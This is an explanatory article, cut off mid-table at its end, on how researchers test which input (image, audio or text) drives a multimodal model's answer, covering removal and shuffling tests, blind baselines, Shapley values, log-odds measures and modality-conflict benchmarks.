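# Which input drives a multimodal model's answer, and how to isolate it

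## What does it mean for one input to drive the answer?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a single request often mixes several, such as a chart with a written question, an X-ray with a doctor's note, or a spoken command added to a stored conversation. The model's answer may rest on one of these inputs, on several together, or on none, because the model can also draw on facts and associations it learned in training. To find out which, researchers run controlled tests in which they withhold an input, alter it, or make two inputs disagree, and record what happens to the answer.

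Suppose a chart shows a company's sales as 40, an accompanying note puts them at 60, and a user asks for the figure. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) built 229 real items of this kind, each pairing a chart with a written report that supports a different answer to the same question. If a model answers "60" in the sales example, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the note drove the answer, partly because of what happens to the chart and the note inside the model.

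### How images and sound enter a language model

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers then process the whole sequence of vectors. Images and sound must take the same form. In the usual design, a separate network called the encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each one. A connecting layer converts these vectors to the format of the word vectors, and they join the word vectors in the sequence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this design in the technical reports of all the models they evaluated in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*.

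The conversion usually involves heavy compression. Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each image slice from 1,024 tokens to 64, and each second of sound from 50 tokens to 10. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that uses one audio token for roughly every 160 milliseconds and arranges sound, video frames and text by time in a single sequence. If the encoder's output no longer distinguishes a bar at 40 from a bar at 45, the later layers cannot recover the difference.

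*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models, including some with other designs. Fuyu-8B has no image encoder and feeds in the raw patches through a simple projection. Emu3 converts the picture into discrete tokens from the same vocabulary as its words. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and instead uses cross-attention, a set of layers that let the language model look up information in the image vectors.

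Tokens carry marks of their origin when they enter the language model. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell image tokens from caption tokens at that point, and it made no errors on any model they tried. Many models also receive special marker tokens around the image. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) adds that the encoder has already organised image tokens by meaning when they arrive, whereas text tokens acquire their meaning gradually over the layers. But the layers then mix information between positions, and the output is plain text, so "60" looks the same whether it came from the note, a number on the chart's axis, or somewhere else.

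### What else could have produced the answer

An answer can also come from knowledge stored in training instead of either input. Vankadaru and DuTell use a picture of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. A model asked to name the bird may answer "parrot", because pirates usually come with parrots, and the reply is so fluent that the user cannot tell the image played no part. In the sales case, the company may be famous, and 60 may be the figure that appeared on thousands of web pages. The model would then have replied "60" even without the note.

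Background instructions are another input that can drive the answer. They set the context for a task without being the evidence, and include a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), a persona, a case history, or a statement of what is normal. For example, "The attached note is an early draft" contains no sales figure but could easily change which figure the model gives. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) paired speech recordings with transcripts that contradicted them on one detail. With the same recordings and transcripts, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the transcript in 19.0% of conflicts when the prompt warned that it might contain errors, but in 3.8% when the prompt described it as "deliberately corrupted". Whether a text is background or evidence can depend on the question. A patient's history is background if the question is what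 the scan shows, but evidence if the question is what illness the patient has.

A correct answer does not by itself show which input produced it. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an image of a purple frog with a caption that calls it green. A model told to go by the image correctly answers "purple". To learn whether the image produced that answer, one has to recolour the frog orange and ask again. If the answer is based on the image, it should change to "orange", and it should stay the same if only the caption changes.

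A wrong answer is ambiguous in a different way. *Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is given a recording of an alarm and a text saying that no alarm went off, and that answers "no alarm". Either the model failed to detect the alarm in the recording, or it detected the alarm but followed the text. The output is the same in both cases, but the first failure calls for a better audio encoder and the second for a better way of resolving conflicts between inputs.

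Asking a model which input it relied on may not give a reliable answer. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested something close to this with ten vision-language models. They withheld one input, had the model predict whether its answer would change once it received that input, and then supplied it. When the task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, the median rate of change was 70.1%. On the other three tasks, it ranged from 7.4% to 34.4%. The median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on every task. Some of the gap comes from the prompt, which told models that repeating their answer was the expected response if the missing input would add nothing. Without that cue, the median predicted rate for two of the models on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but the predicted rates were still mostly lower than the actual ones.

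### Four meanings of "drives the answer"

The phrase covers at least four claims, and each has its own test.

To test whether one input is sufficient for an answer, researchers give the model only that input and the question, which is called a single-input condition. If the model still answers "60" when given only the note, the note is sufficient for that answer. Sufficiency is a weak claim because the model also sees the question and any answer options, and may rely heavily on those. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) labels a test item redundant when people can pick the right answer from the image and the options, and can also pick it from the question and the options. They may use quite different cues in the two cases. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a medical model that received only the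 question text scored 55.3% on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, higher than two systems that also received the X-ray.

Dependence is a different claim. It means that the answer changes when someone removes or alters the input. Removing the chart leaves nothing to contradict the note. Redrawing the bar at 45 instead shows whether the answer changes to match the chart.

A modality conflict is a case in which two inputs support different answers to the same question, as the chart and the note do. A model's modality preference is how often, or how strongly, it gives the answer that one modality supports. Before testing conflicts, Zhang and colleagues made sure that every model could answer from either input alone with accuracy above 95%. In conflicts, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, still followed the image in only 13.4% of the cases where it followed one of the two inputs.

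The last claim is about amount: an input accounts for some measurable share of the output. A single word is too coarse for that, and researchers turn to the probabilities behind it. The usual scale is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

$$\text{log-odds of 40 over 60} = \ln\frac{P(40)}{P(60)}$$

Log-odds of zero mean the model is undecided between 40 and 60. Positive values favour 40 and negative values favour 60. If the model receives only the question, without the chart or note, and 40 gets 40% of the probability shared by the two answers, the log-odds are ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. This is the prior, the model's preference before it receives the evidence. It reflects stored knowledge and any hints in the question's wording. If adding only the chart raises 40's share to 95%, the log-odds become ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The chart's evidence strength is the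 resulting shift in log-odds, 2.94 + 0.41 = 3.35.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) take these measurements, first the prior and then each input alone, and convert a log-odds value *s* back into a probability with 1/(1 + e^−s^). Unlike a percentage point, one unit of log-odds represents the same amount of evidence anywhere on the scale. Adding one unit moves an undecided model from 50% to 73%, but a confident one only from 95% to 98%. Cue combination, a theory from research on human perception, uses the same quantities to explain how several uncertain sources merge into one judgement.

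Log-odds don't always match behaviour, though. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on arithmetic problems, the answer the model scored as most likely matched the one it wrote in 75.4% of 26,893 cases. One likely reason for the mismatches is that they scored the bare answers, without any reasoning steps before them.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) divides the change in a classifier's log-odds between its image and text inputs. It starts from altered reference versions of both inputs, restores the real image alone and then the real text alone, and records how far the log-odds move each time. Any part of the total change that these two steps don't explain counts as a joint effect. Each share depends on the choice of reference inputs. Shapley values, a related method from game theory, also divide a total among its contributors.

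### How the four come apart

If the chart and the note in the example both give 40, each input is sufficient, but the answer depends on neither because the model still replies "40" when either one is removed. Since the inputs agree, this case can't show which one the model prefers. The shares can be calculated using missing inputs as the baseline. If the note alone also raises the probability of "40" to 95%, and the two inputs together raise it to 97%, then each input on its own raises the log-odds by 3.35. Together they raise the log-odds by only 3.88, which is less than the 6.70 obtained by adding their separate effects. The joint effect is therefore −2.82, which reflects the overlap. By absolute size, the shares are 35% for the chart, 35% for the note and 30% for the overlap. Each input therefore gets about a third of the credit, even though the model would give the same answer without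 it.

In the original conflict, suppose that the model gives 60 a probability of 98% when it sees only the note, and 82% when it also sees the chart. It answers "60" both times, but adding the chart shifts the log-odds by 2.4 towards 40, a large influence that the answer alone doesn't show.

Sometimes neither input is any use alone. If the chart shows three coloured bars without names, and the note explains that the company's bar is the blue one, the model needs both to answer. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) calls such information synergistic, as opposed to redundant (both inputs supply it) or unique (only one does). Javadov and colleagues sorted answers similarly, by checking whether the text alone or the image alone reproduced the answer that the model gave with both. On the film task, neither did so for 38% of the items. By the models' own accounts, the figure was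 14.3%. The 38% is probably somewhat high, because each answer on this task is a set of genres, and a difference of one genre counts as a failure to reproduce it.

Real results show the same divergence. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, had models classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with clinical text about the patient alongside. These are the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5:

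| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83% |
| Text only | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% |
| Matching text, X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 82% |
| Matching X-ray, text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% |

With the X-ray alone, GPT-5 scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so the X-ray holds evidence that the model can use. But when the text was also present, swapping the X-ray for a contrary one lowered accuracy by only one point. Swapping in text from an opposite patient instead left accuracy at 18%, almost exactly what a model with no access to the X-ray would have scored. If the text leads to the right label 83% of the time, text from an opposite patient should lead to the wrong one about 83% of the time, which leaves 17%. Some reliance on the text is reasonable because it was the better guide of the two, but near-total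 reliance is harder to defend.

### Why it matters which input it was

In a hospital, the text accompanying an image may be out of date or belong to another patient. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) paired 240 chest X-ray cases with radiologist-checked notes, reports or referral reasons, some accurate and some rewritten to suggest a different finding. GPT-5.5 named the right finding in 30.4% of cases from the image alone, and in 10.8% with a misleading preliminary note. Across ten models, when misleading text overturned a correct answer, the new answer was the one the text suggested 74.6% of the time, so the text was steering the answers as well as making them less accurate. The models were poor at interpreting X-rays to begin with (the best got 35.8% right, with twelve labels to choose from), so there were fairly few correct answers to overturn. Leaving out the notes would be a poor remedy,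 because GPT-5.5 reached 70.8% with an accurate note, although that note came from the report on the same X-ray and so largely gave the answer away.

Speech raises a similar problem when a voice assistant mishears a request and the user corrects it aloud, because the conversation history still contains the error. Billa tested a simplified version by pairing a recording with a transcript that had one detail changed, with instructions to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, but still followed the faulty transcript in 16.6% of the conflicts. Timing can make the problem worse if the assistant also acts on what it receives. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, proposes a test in which a later phrase cancels a condition the user set earlier, after the agent has prepared a plan. The evaluator would then check which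 steps the agent revised and whether it had already acted before the correction took effect.

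## How much of the answer remains when an input is removed or replaced?

Researchers can easily test whether a model's answer depends on an input by removing or altering the input and asking again. But the result also reflects what replaces the input and how they score what remains of the answer.

### Ways to take an input away

The simplest method is to send the question with no image, as if an upload had failed. This changes more than the evidence, because a model that notices the image is missing may decline to answer or start guessing. A blank image keeps the request in its usual form, although an all-black picture is itself an unusual input. Shuffling gives each question an image from another question in the same test, so the images are ordinary but no longer match their questions. Researchers can also choose the replacement by type, such as swapping one company's sales chart for another's.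 The two charts look similar, so if the answer changes, the cause is the chart's specific content and not its general appearance.

| What replaces the chart | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The question | The model may decline or switch to guessing |
| A blank image | The format of the request | The model may react oddly to an unusual input |
| A random image from the same test | The format and the usual range of images | The wrong image may mislead the model |
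| Another company's chart | The format and the type of image | The new chart may happen to support the same answer |

The choice of replacement image has a large effect on the results. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often open models answered as though an unsuitable image supported the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 73.9% of questions with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same domain (such as one chest X-ray in place of another), and 23.7% with an image from a different domain. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a reply that described the wrong image didn't count as a failure, and a black image offers little to describe. Adding an instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. All these rates are probably somewhat high, because the model that judged the replies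 flagged more of them than human annotators did.

### Early blind baselines

A blind baseline is the score that a model gets from the questions without the images. It can be high for a dull reason. If "two" is the commonest answer to questions that begin "How many", a model can answer "two" every time and often be right, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) point out in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*

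Guessing of this kind worked well on the original VQA dataset of 2015, an early collection of questions about images. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the repeated attempts since then to prevent it. VQAv2, in 2017, gave each question two images with different answers, so a model that ignores the images can get at most one of the two right. In 2018, VQA-CP changed how common each answer was between the training and test questions, which penalised models that had learned the usual answers. The pattern continues with MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and its successor MMMU-Pro, whose designers removed questions that text-only models could solve.

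### How much accuracy survives without the image

The filtering did not remove the problem. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, with and without the images. They define a mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues also report that more than half of the accuracy remained in every pairing of a model with a benchmark, which means every mirage score was above 0.5.

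That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them. The ratio of the two gives a score of 0.63. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, and subtracting 25 points from both figures lowers the ratio to 0.45. On yes-or-no questions, such as those used from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model that guesses at random without the image will score above 0.5 unless it answers every question correctly with the image.

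The claim about every pairing also conflicts with other figures in the paper. Based on the counts of correct answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA and 37.9% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. With images, it scored 68.8% and 77.8%, so the images added slightly more accuracy than the text alone provided. The counts may come from a separate run. The models did much better than chance without images, but "every pair" is probably too strong.

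The text of a question can contain more clues than a person would notice. To test this, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by learning patterns in how the benchmark's questions and options were written.

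Models often give no sign that an image is missing. On 200 questions about absent images, the leading models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90–100% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Across 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, it did better without this warning in 23, worse in five, and equally well in two. A blind baseline that asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

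Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model not warned that the image is missing behaves as though it exists, and so draws on associations that it doesn't use when guessing. They did not test this by examining the model's internal activity. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some answers come directly from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity which answers would stay much the same without the image, but they did not show that the two processes are separate causes, which they leave to later work.

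Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of each of three benchmarks. Luck explains much of the loss. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, compared with the 77% removed from MicroVQA. With images present, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the remaining score reflects both poor vision and misleading text. The method can be used to compare the models involved in the filtering, as its designers intended, but it doesn't measure how well a model uses images in absolute terms.

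### Forty-six percent, and what guessing contributes

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar count in October 2026, with five models and 4,751 questions from ten domains, ranging from pathology slides to scanned documents. At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. This figure depends on how many models are included, and dropping any one lowered it to between 38.3% and 45.6%.

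The count depends heavily on the question format. It included 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. For yes-or-no questions, it included 86.2%, compared with 96.9% for random guessing. The models fell below these levels partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. For the open-ended questions, where guessing rarely helps, the published figures imply that about 17% were answerable without the image. This is probably the better guide to how much the wording alone reveals.

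The accuracy gain from adding the image ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one domain to 77.3 in another, so an average across domains would describe none of them well. The gains also exclude many empty replies. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of questions without the image and 38.4% with it, possibly because of a tight limit on output length, so its gains are based on only 805 questions.

Why would a model trained on images learn to do without them? Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer, and the penalty for failing to do so is the loss. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best possible model that ignores the image falls short of the best model overall by

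$$\text{extra loss} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. *H* measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, first given only the question, then given the image as well. If the question already narrows the answer down to one or two likely candidates, the image removes little further uncertainty, and training puts little pressure on the model to use it.

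Ordinary training also includes no examples where the model should decline to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with only their correct images, it answered 96.4% of the time when it lacked valid evidence, up from 44.7%. Adding examples with blank or wrong images and a refusal as the target lowered that rate to 6.1%. However, the retrained model also declined 22.2% of the questions that had the right image, up from 1.6%.

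### Shuffling the question as well as the image

Blind baselines don't measure the reverse case, in which the model barely needs the question. Madaan and colleagues tested both cases on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured accuracy with the original image and question, then with the image, the question, or both swapped for random ones. Each answer was the majority vote of three models from Cambrian-1, an open family from 2024.

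In one example, the models still chose the right answer about the layers of the Earth when the picture showed a brain. In another, they identified a symbiotic relationship from the picture although the question asked about something unrelated. The answer options evidently helped in such cases, since a model can pick the option that best fits whichever input remains.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs. Two of these, POPE and MME, include questions with yes and no answers about the same images, so neither the image nor the question is enough alone. When the original question was paired with a random image, accuracy exceeded chance by 26 points on GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes, by 17.5 on ScienceQA and by 11.35 on MMMU. Many benchmarks designed to prevent text-only answers could be answered from the image alone. The models tested are old, but the weakness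 is partly in the benchmarks, so newer models can exploit it too.

Madaan and colleagues prefer shuffling to blank inputs because each image and question stays realistic. But a random image also adds false evidence, so if accuracy falls after a shuffle, the model may have needed the original image, or the new one may have misled it.

### The effect of having any image at all

Adding an image to a text can change a model's answer because of what the image shows or simply because an image is present. To separate these effects, a study needs at least three versions, or arms, of each item: the text alone, the text with a matching image, and the text with a misleading image.

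Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, used this design to test thirteen vision-language models as judges, which label text in place of human annotators. Each of 200 sentences contained a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", used either figuratively or literally. The judges had to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, from the sentence alone. The matching image showed the sentence's meaning of the phrase, and the misleading image showed the other meaning. The main prompt told the judges to ignore the image, so changing the image should not have changed any label.

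The judges reacted to the presence of an image much more than to what it depicted. Adding the misleading image changed 19.4% of the labels, and adding the matching image changed 20.5%. Without the matching image as a third arm, the first result would have suggested that the misleading content caused the changes. The two images led to different labels in 17.1% of cases, and the label moved towards the meaning shown in only 37% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

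Some of this is general instability, since deleting the paragraph that told judges to ignore the image changed 11.6% of the labels even when the image stayed the same. The task was also delicate, and human annotators agreed only moderately. For the seven judges closest to human labelling, 71% of the label differences between the two images did not involve a switch between figurative and literal. The result applies to images that are irrelevant to the task. In other settings, an input's content can matter a great deal. For example, text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis reversed most of GPT-5's X-ray labels.

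The judges agreed with the human majority on 54.4% of items with no image, 53.7% with a matching image and 54.7% with a misleading one. About a fifth of the labels changed, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains and losses cancelled out. A removal test should therefore count how many answers changed as well as how many were right.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The accuracy drops measured by removal tests can also add up to more than the inputs' combined contribution. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.25 with neither input, 0.60 with only the text, 0.40 with only the image and 0.90 with both. Removing the image lowers accuracy by 0.30, and removing the text lowers it by 0.50. These drops total 0.80, but the two inputs together raised accuracy by only 0.65. The extra 0.15 is the part of the gain that requires both inputs, which is included in both drops.

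Shapley values avoid the double counting. They add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and give each input the average of what it adds. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, give the formula for input *i* as

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i) \right]$$

where *n* is the number of inputs, *P~i~* is the set of inputs added before *i*, and *r* is the score with a given set, such as accuracy or the probability of an answer. Two inputs have only two orders:

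| Order | What the text adds | What the image adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Image first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.225 |

The shares of 0.425 for the text and 0.225 for the image add up to the full gain of 0.65. The interaction is the extra amount that each input adds when the other is already present, 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.15. The text's share is its solo gain of 0.35 plus half of the interaction, and the image's share is its solo gain of 0.15 plus the other half. When inputs overlap, the interaction is negative, as in the earlier case where the chart and the note both supported 40. In that case, each has a Shapley value of 1.94, half of their combined effect on the log-odds.

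This is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that adds nothing gets zero, and when two scores are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares for the separate scores. A study that reports only the shares leaves out whether the model combined its inputs. If the text alone gave 0.675 and the image alone 0.475, with the other two accuracies unchanged, the shares would again be 0.425 and 0.225, but the interaction would be zero.

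Researchers often apply the method to smaller pieces, such as words, image patches, video frames or short stretches of sound. Twenty pieces have more than a million possible subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

### Absolute and signed values

Parcalabescu and Frank object to measuring reliance by accuracy, since a model can use both inputs and still be wrong. They instead compute how much each word and image patch contributed to the probability of the model's own output, sum the absolute values for each modality, and report each modality's share of the total. Text had the larger share on every task in all four models they tested, which were small and date from 2023 and 2024. Images contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they answered.

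Summing contributions without their signs measures how much an input affected the model's output, rather than how far it supported the answer. For example, if one image patch raises an answer's score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the image's signed contribution is zero, but its absolute contribution is 0.6. Random errors in the estimates also tend to accumulate in the absolute total instead of canceling as they would in the signed one.

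In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions about music recordings. Qwen-Audio got 44% right with an audio share of 0.23, whereas MU-LLaMA got 30% right with a share of 0.50. MU-LLaMA's higher share doesn't show that it used the audio well, because the share is based on absolute values and its negative audio contributions were as strong as its positive ones. Qwen-Audio's contributions were smaller but better placed. For example, when it correctly reported a bell, the positive audio contributions were strongest around the moment the bell rang.

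The audio share also depended on the task. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead of choosing an option, its audio share rose to 0.73. (The paper has "0.73%", presumably a misprint, since that would be a fall.) An audio share therefore applies to a model on a particular task, not to the model in general.

### How many pieces each input has

When a long video supplies 180 frames alongside a short question, the video can have a large total contribution even though each frame contributes only a little. Pollard and Wray therefore treat the video, the question and the answer options as three inputs, and report both the total contribution of each and the average per piece. For FrozenBiLM, an early model that took in 10 frames, video had 9% of the total on one dataset, but 31% when they compared averages per piece. Across six models and four datasets, with 50 or 60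 questions from each dataset, video's share of the total was below an equal third for every model except VideoLLaMA3, which used up to 180 frames. The average frame contributed less than the average piece of text.

*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) studies nine models that take video and sound. Its method divides the logit of each generated word (its raw score before conversion to a probability) among the tokens that the model read, without removing any of them. Video contributed more than audio in total in all nine models, but audio contributed more per token in eight. For words that name the source of a sound in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's captions, video supplied 41% of the logit and audio 5%, but audio supplied slightly more per token.

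Another option is to equalise the counts. Morais and Fuentes cut the sound into as many segments as there are text tokens, so a 10-second clip with 100 text tokens becomes 100-millisecond segments. These may be too short to contain anything recognisable, and their length changes with the wording of the question. The modality's total is more relevant to which input drove an answer, because a user supplies the whole video, not an average frame. The per-token figure is more useful for judging how efficiently a model represents each kind of input.

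### What stands in for a missing input

Every Shapley value needs a score for the cases in which inputs are absent, and the choice of substitute can even change the sign of the result. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models a video, a sound and a text that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog. People could identify the subject from any one of the three about equally well, with success rates of 93–95%. The models then answered a factual question about it, with an option to abstain. To "remove" an input, the researchers replaced it with material about something else. The table gives accuracy on the artificially generated clips:

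| Inputs left intact | Average of ten models | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Video, audio and text | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Audio and text | 83.9% | 82.4% |
| Video and text | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% | 62.0% |
| Text only | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Video only | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Audio only | 36.4% | 10.2% |
| None | 52.6% | 81.8% |

Text had the largest Shapley value in all ten models. One reason may be that the texts were narrative passages with richer information than the clips. Audio had a negative value in seven models, and Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that it is "actively detrimental" in most of them.

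The bottom two rows of the table suggest that Gemini 2.0's negative audio value may come from a change in the correct response rather than from misleading sound. With no input intact, the correct response is nearly always to abstain, and Gemini 2.0 scored 81.8% largely by doing so. With only the audio intact, the correct response becomes the factual answer, and the score falls to 10.2%. A model that abstains both times goes from right to wrong even if the sound did nothing to mislead it. This step contributes −0.239 to Gemini 2.0's audio value of −0.24. The other three steps, which add audio when the video, the text or both are already intact, contribute almost nothing. In all ten models, the sign of the audio value matches whether accuracy rises or falls between the bottom two rows. The scores show that the models gain little from audio once they have the other inputs and rely on it poorly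 when the other two are replaced, but they don't show that sound does harm.

"Audio only" is also a misleading label for that condition, because the video and text are still there, usually depicting two other things, and nothing in the request indicates that the model should rely on the sound. The answer options appear to help by narrowing the choice. When the researchers removed the options for two of the models, accuracy with a single intact input fell from about 66% to about 6%. The condition therefore partly tests how models handle conflicting inputs and doesn't measure what they can do with sound alone.

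Silence isn't always a neutral substitute for sound. In both versions of MiniCPM-o that Cascone and colleagues tested, replacing the sound with silence raised the average logit of the words they examined. Taken at face value, this would mean the real sound had counted against words that correctly described the scene. Hiding both the sound and the video in MiniCPM-o 4.5 raised the median logit from 106.75 to 129.38.

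### Are the altered cases too unnatural?

All these methods judge a model's normal answer by what the model does in a case that may never arise in ordinary use. Morais and Fuentes add that removing a whole modality hides how the model combines its inputs when it has both. Sometimes the unusual case is the one of interest. For example, a hospital that wants to know what happens when an X-ray fails to upload should test the model with no X-ray. The objection is stronger when researchers use the result to explain how the model normally answers.

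Removing an input can understate its effect if another input compensates for the loss. When Cascone and colleagues silenced the sound for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio contribution to words naming a sound's source fell by 0.66 on average, but the video contribution rose by 0.69. The logits barely changed, so a plain removal test would have indicated that the sound didn't matter. Measuring the effect of the sound both with and without the video, as Shapley values require, reveals more of it. For this model, the traced audio contribution and the effect of removal had the same sign for 48% of words when the video stayed in place, and for 95% when the researchers averaged the effects measured with and without the video. Averaging did not help for MiniCPM-o 4.5, where agreement was only 31%, because the substitute for the removed input distorted the result.

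Smaller changes, such as redrawing one bar of the chart, reduce the problem because the chart and the request both stay normal. But they don't show how much the chart contributes overall. To measure that, the researcher still has to choose how to represent a missing chart.

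## When inputs disagree, which one does the model follow?

Researchers test which source a model follows by making the chart and the note disagree, then recording which one the model's answer matches. A removal test can show that an answer depends on the chart, but not which source the model would follow if the two disagreed.

### How to build a conflict

A careful conflict test first checks that the model can answer the question from each input alone. It then presents two inputs together that support different answers, and sorts the replies by whether they match one input's answer, the other's, or neither.

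Zhang and colleagues took these steps in a benchmark called MC², which has 2,000 items in eight categories, including colour, counting and sport. Each item pairs a photograph with a short text written by a language model. In one item, the photograph shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, while the text describes one shaped like a police car. Two fairly weak vision-language models were given each question with the photograph alone and with the text alone, and the benchmark kept only the items they could answer both ways. Human annotators checked that the two inputs conflicted.

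The model under test chooses between two answers. It does so twice, with the options in opposite orders, and its reply counts only if it makes the same choice both times. The score is

$$\text{vision ratio} = \frac{\text{replies that follow the photograph}}{\text{replies that follow the photograph or the text}}$$

A ratio of 50% means no preference.

### What the filters remove

Researchers keep only questions that the model can answer from each input alone, so that a failure to read the chart doesn't count as a preference for the note. But one input can still be stronger evidence than the other. Suppose the model is undecided beforehand, gives "60" a probability of 99.9% when it sees only the note, and gives "40" a probability of 96% when it sees only the chart. Both inputs pass the check, but the note's evidence strength is 6.9 and the chart's is 3.2. Even a model that weighted the two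 modalities equally would answer "60", and the test would record a preference for text.

The filter also leaves mostly easy questions, and a preference on easy questions may not hold on hard ones. If researchers filter separately for each model, they compare models on different questions.

The vision ratio excludes replies that match neither input, so it can be high even when the model follows the image in a minority of conflicts. A model that follows the image in 30 of 100 conflicts, follows the text in 10 and gives some other answer in 60 has a vision ratio of 75%. MC² dropped 20.5% of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's items because the model's replies matched neither input or changed with the order of the options. Reordering the options is most likely to change an answer when the two inputs have nearly equal influence, so dropping order-dependent items tends to make a preference look stronger than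 it is.

Stored knowledge can also affect the result. In one MC² item, the photograph shows white trees and the text describes green ones. Trees are usually green, so a model that answers "green" may be relying on its training rather than the text. Measuring the model's prior would show how large this effect is. Making a second version of each item with the colors swapped between photograph and text would largely cancel it out.

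### Images against text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about such conflicts, that models have "blind faith in text". They tested ten models on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, maths problems and web pages. They presented each question separately with a text that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and an unrelated passage. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

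Their text preference ratio covers only questions where the model gives different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. It is the number of replies that match the text-only answer, divided by the number that match either. These are the ratios for six of the models when the text was misleading:

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
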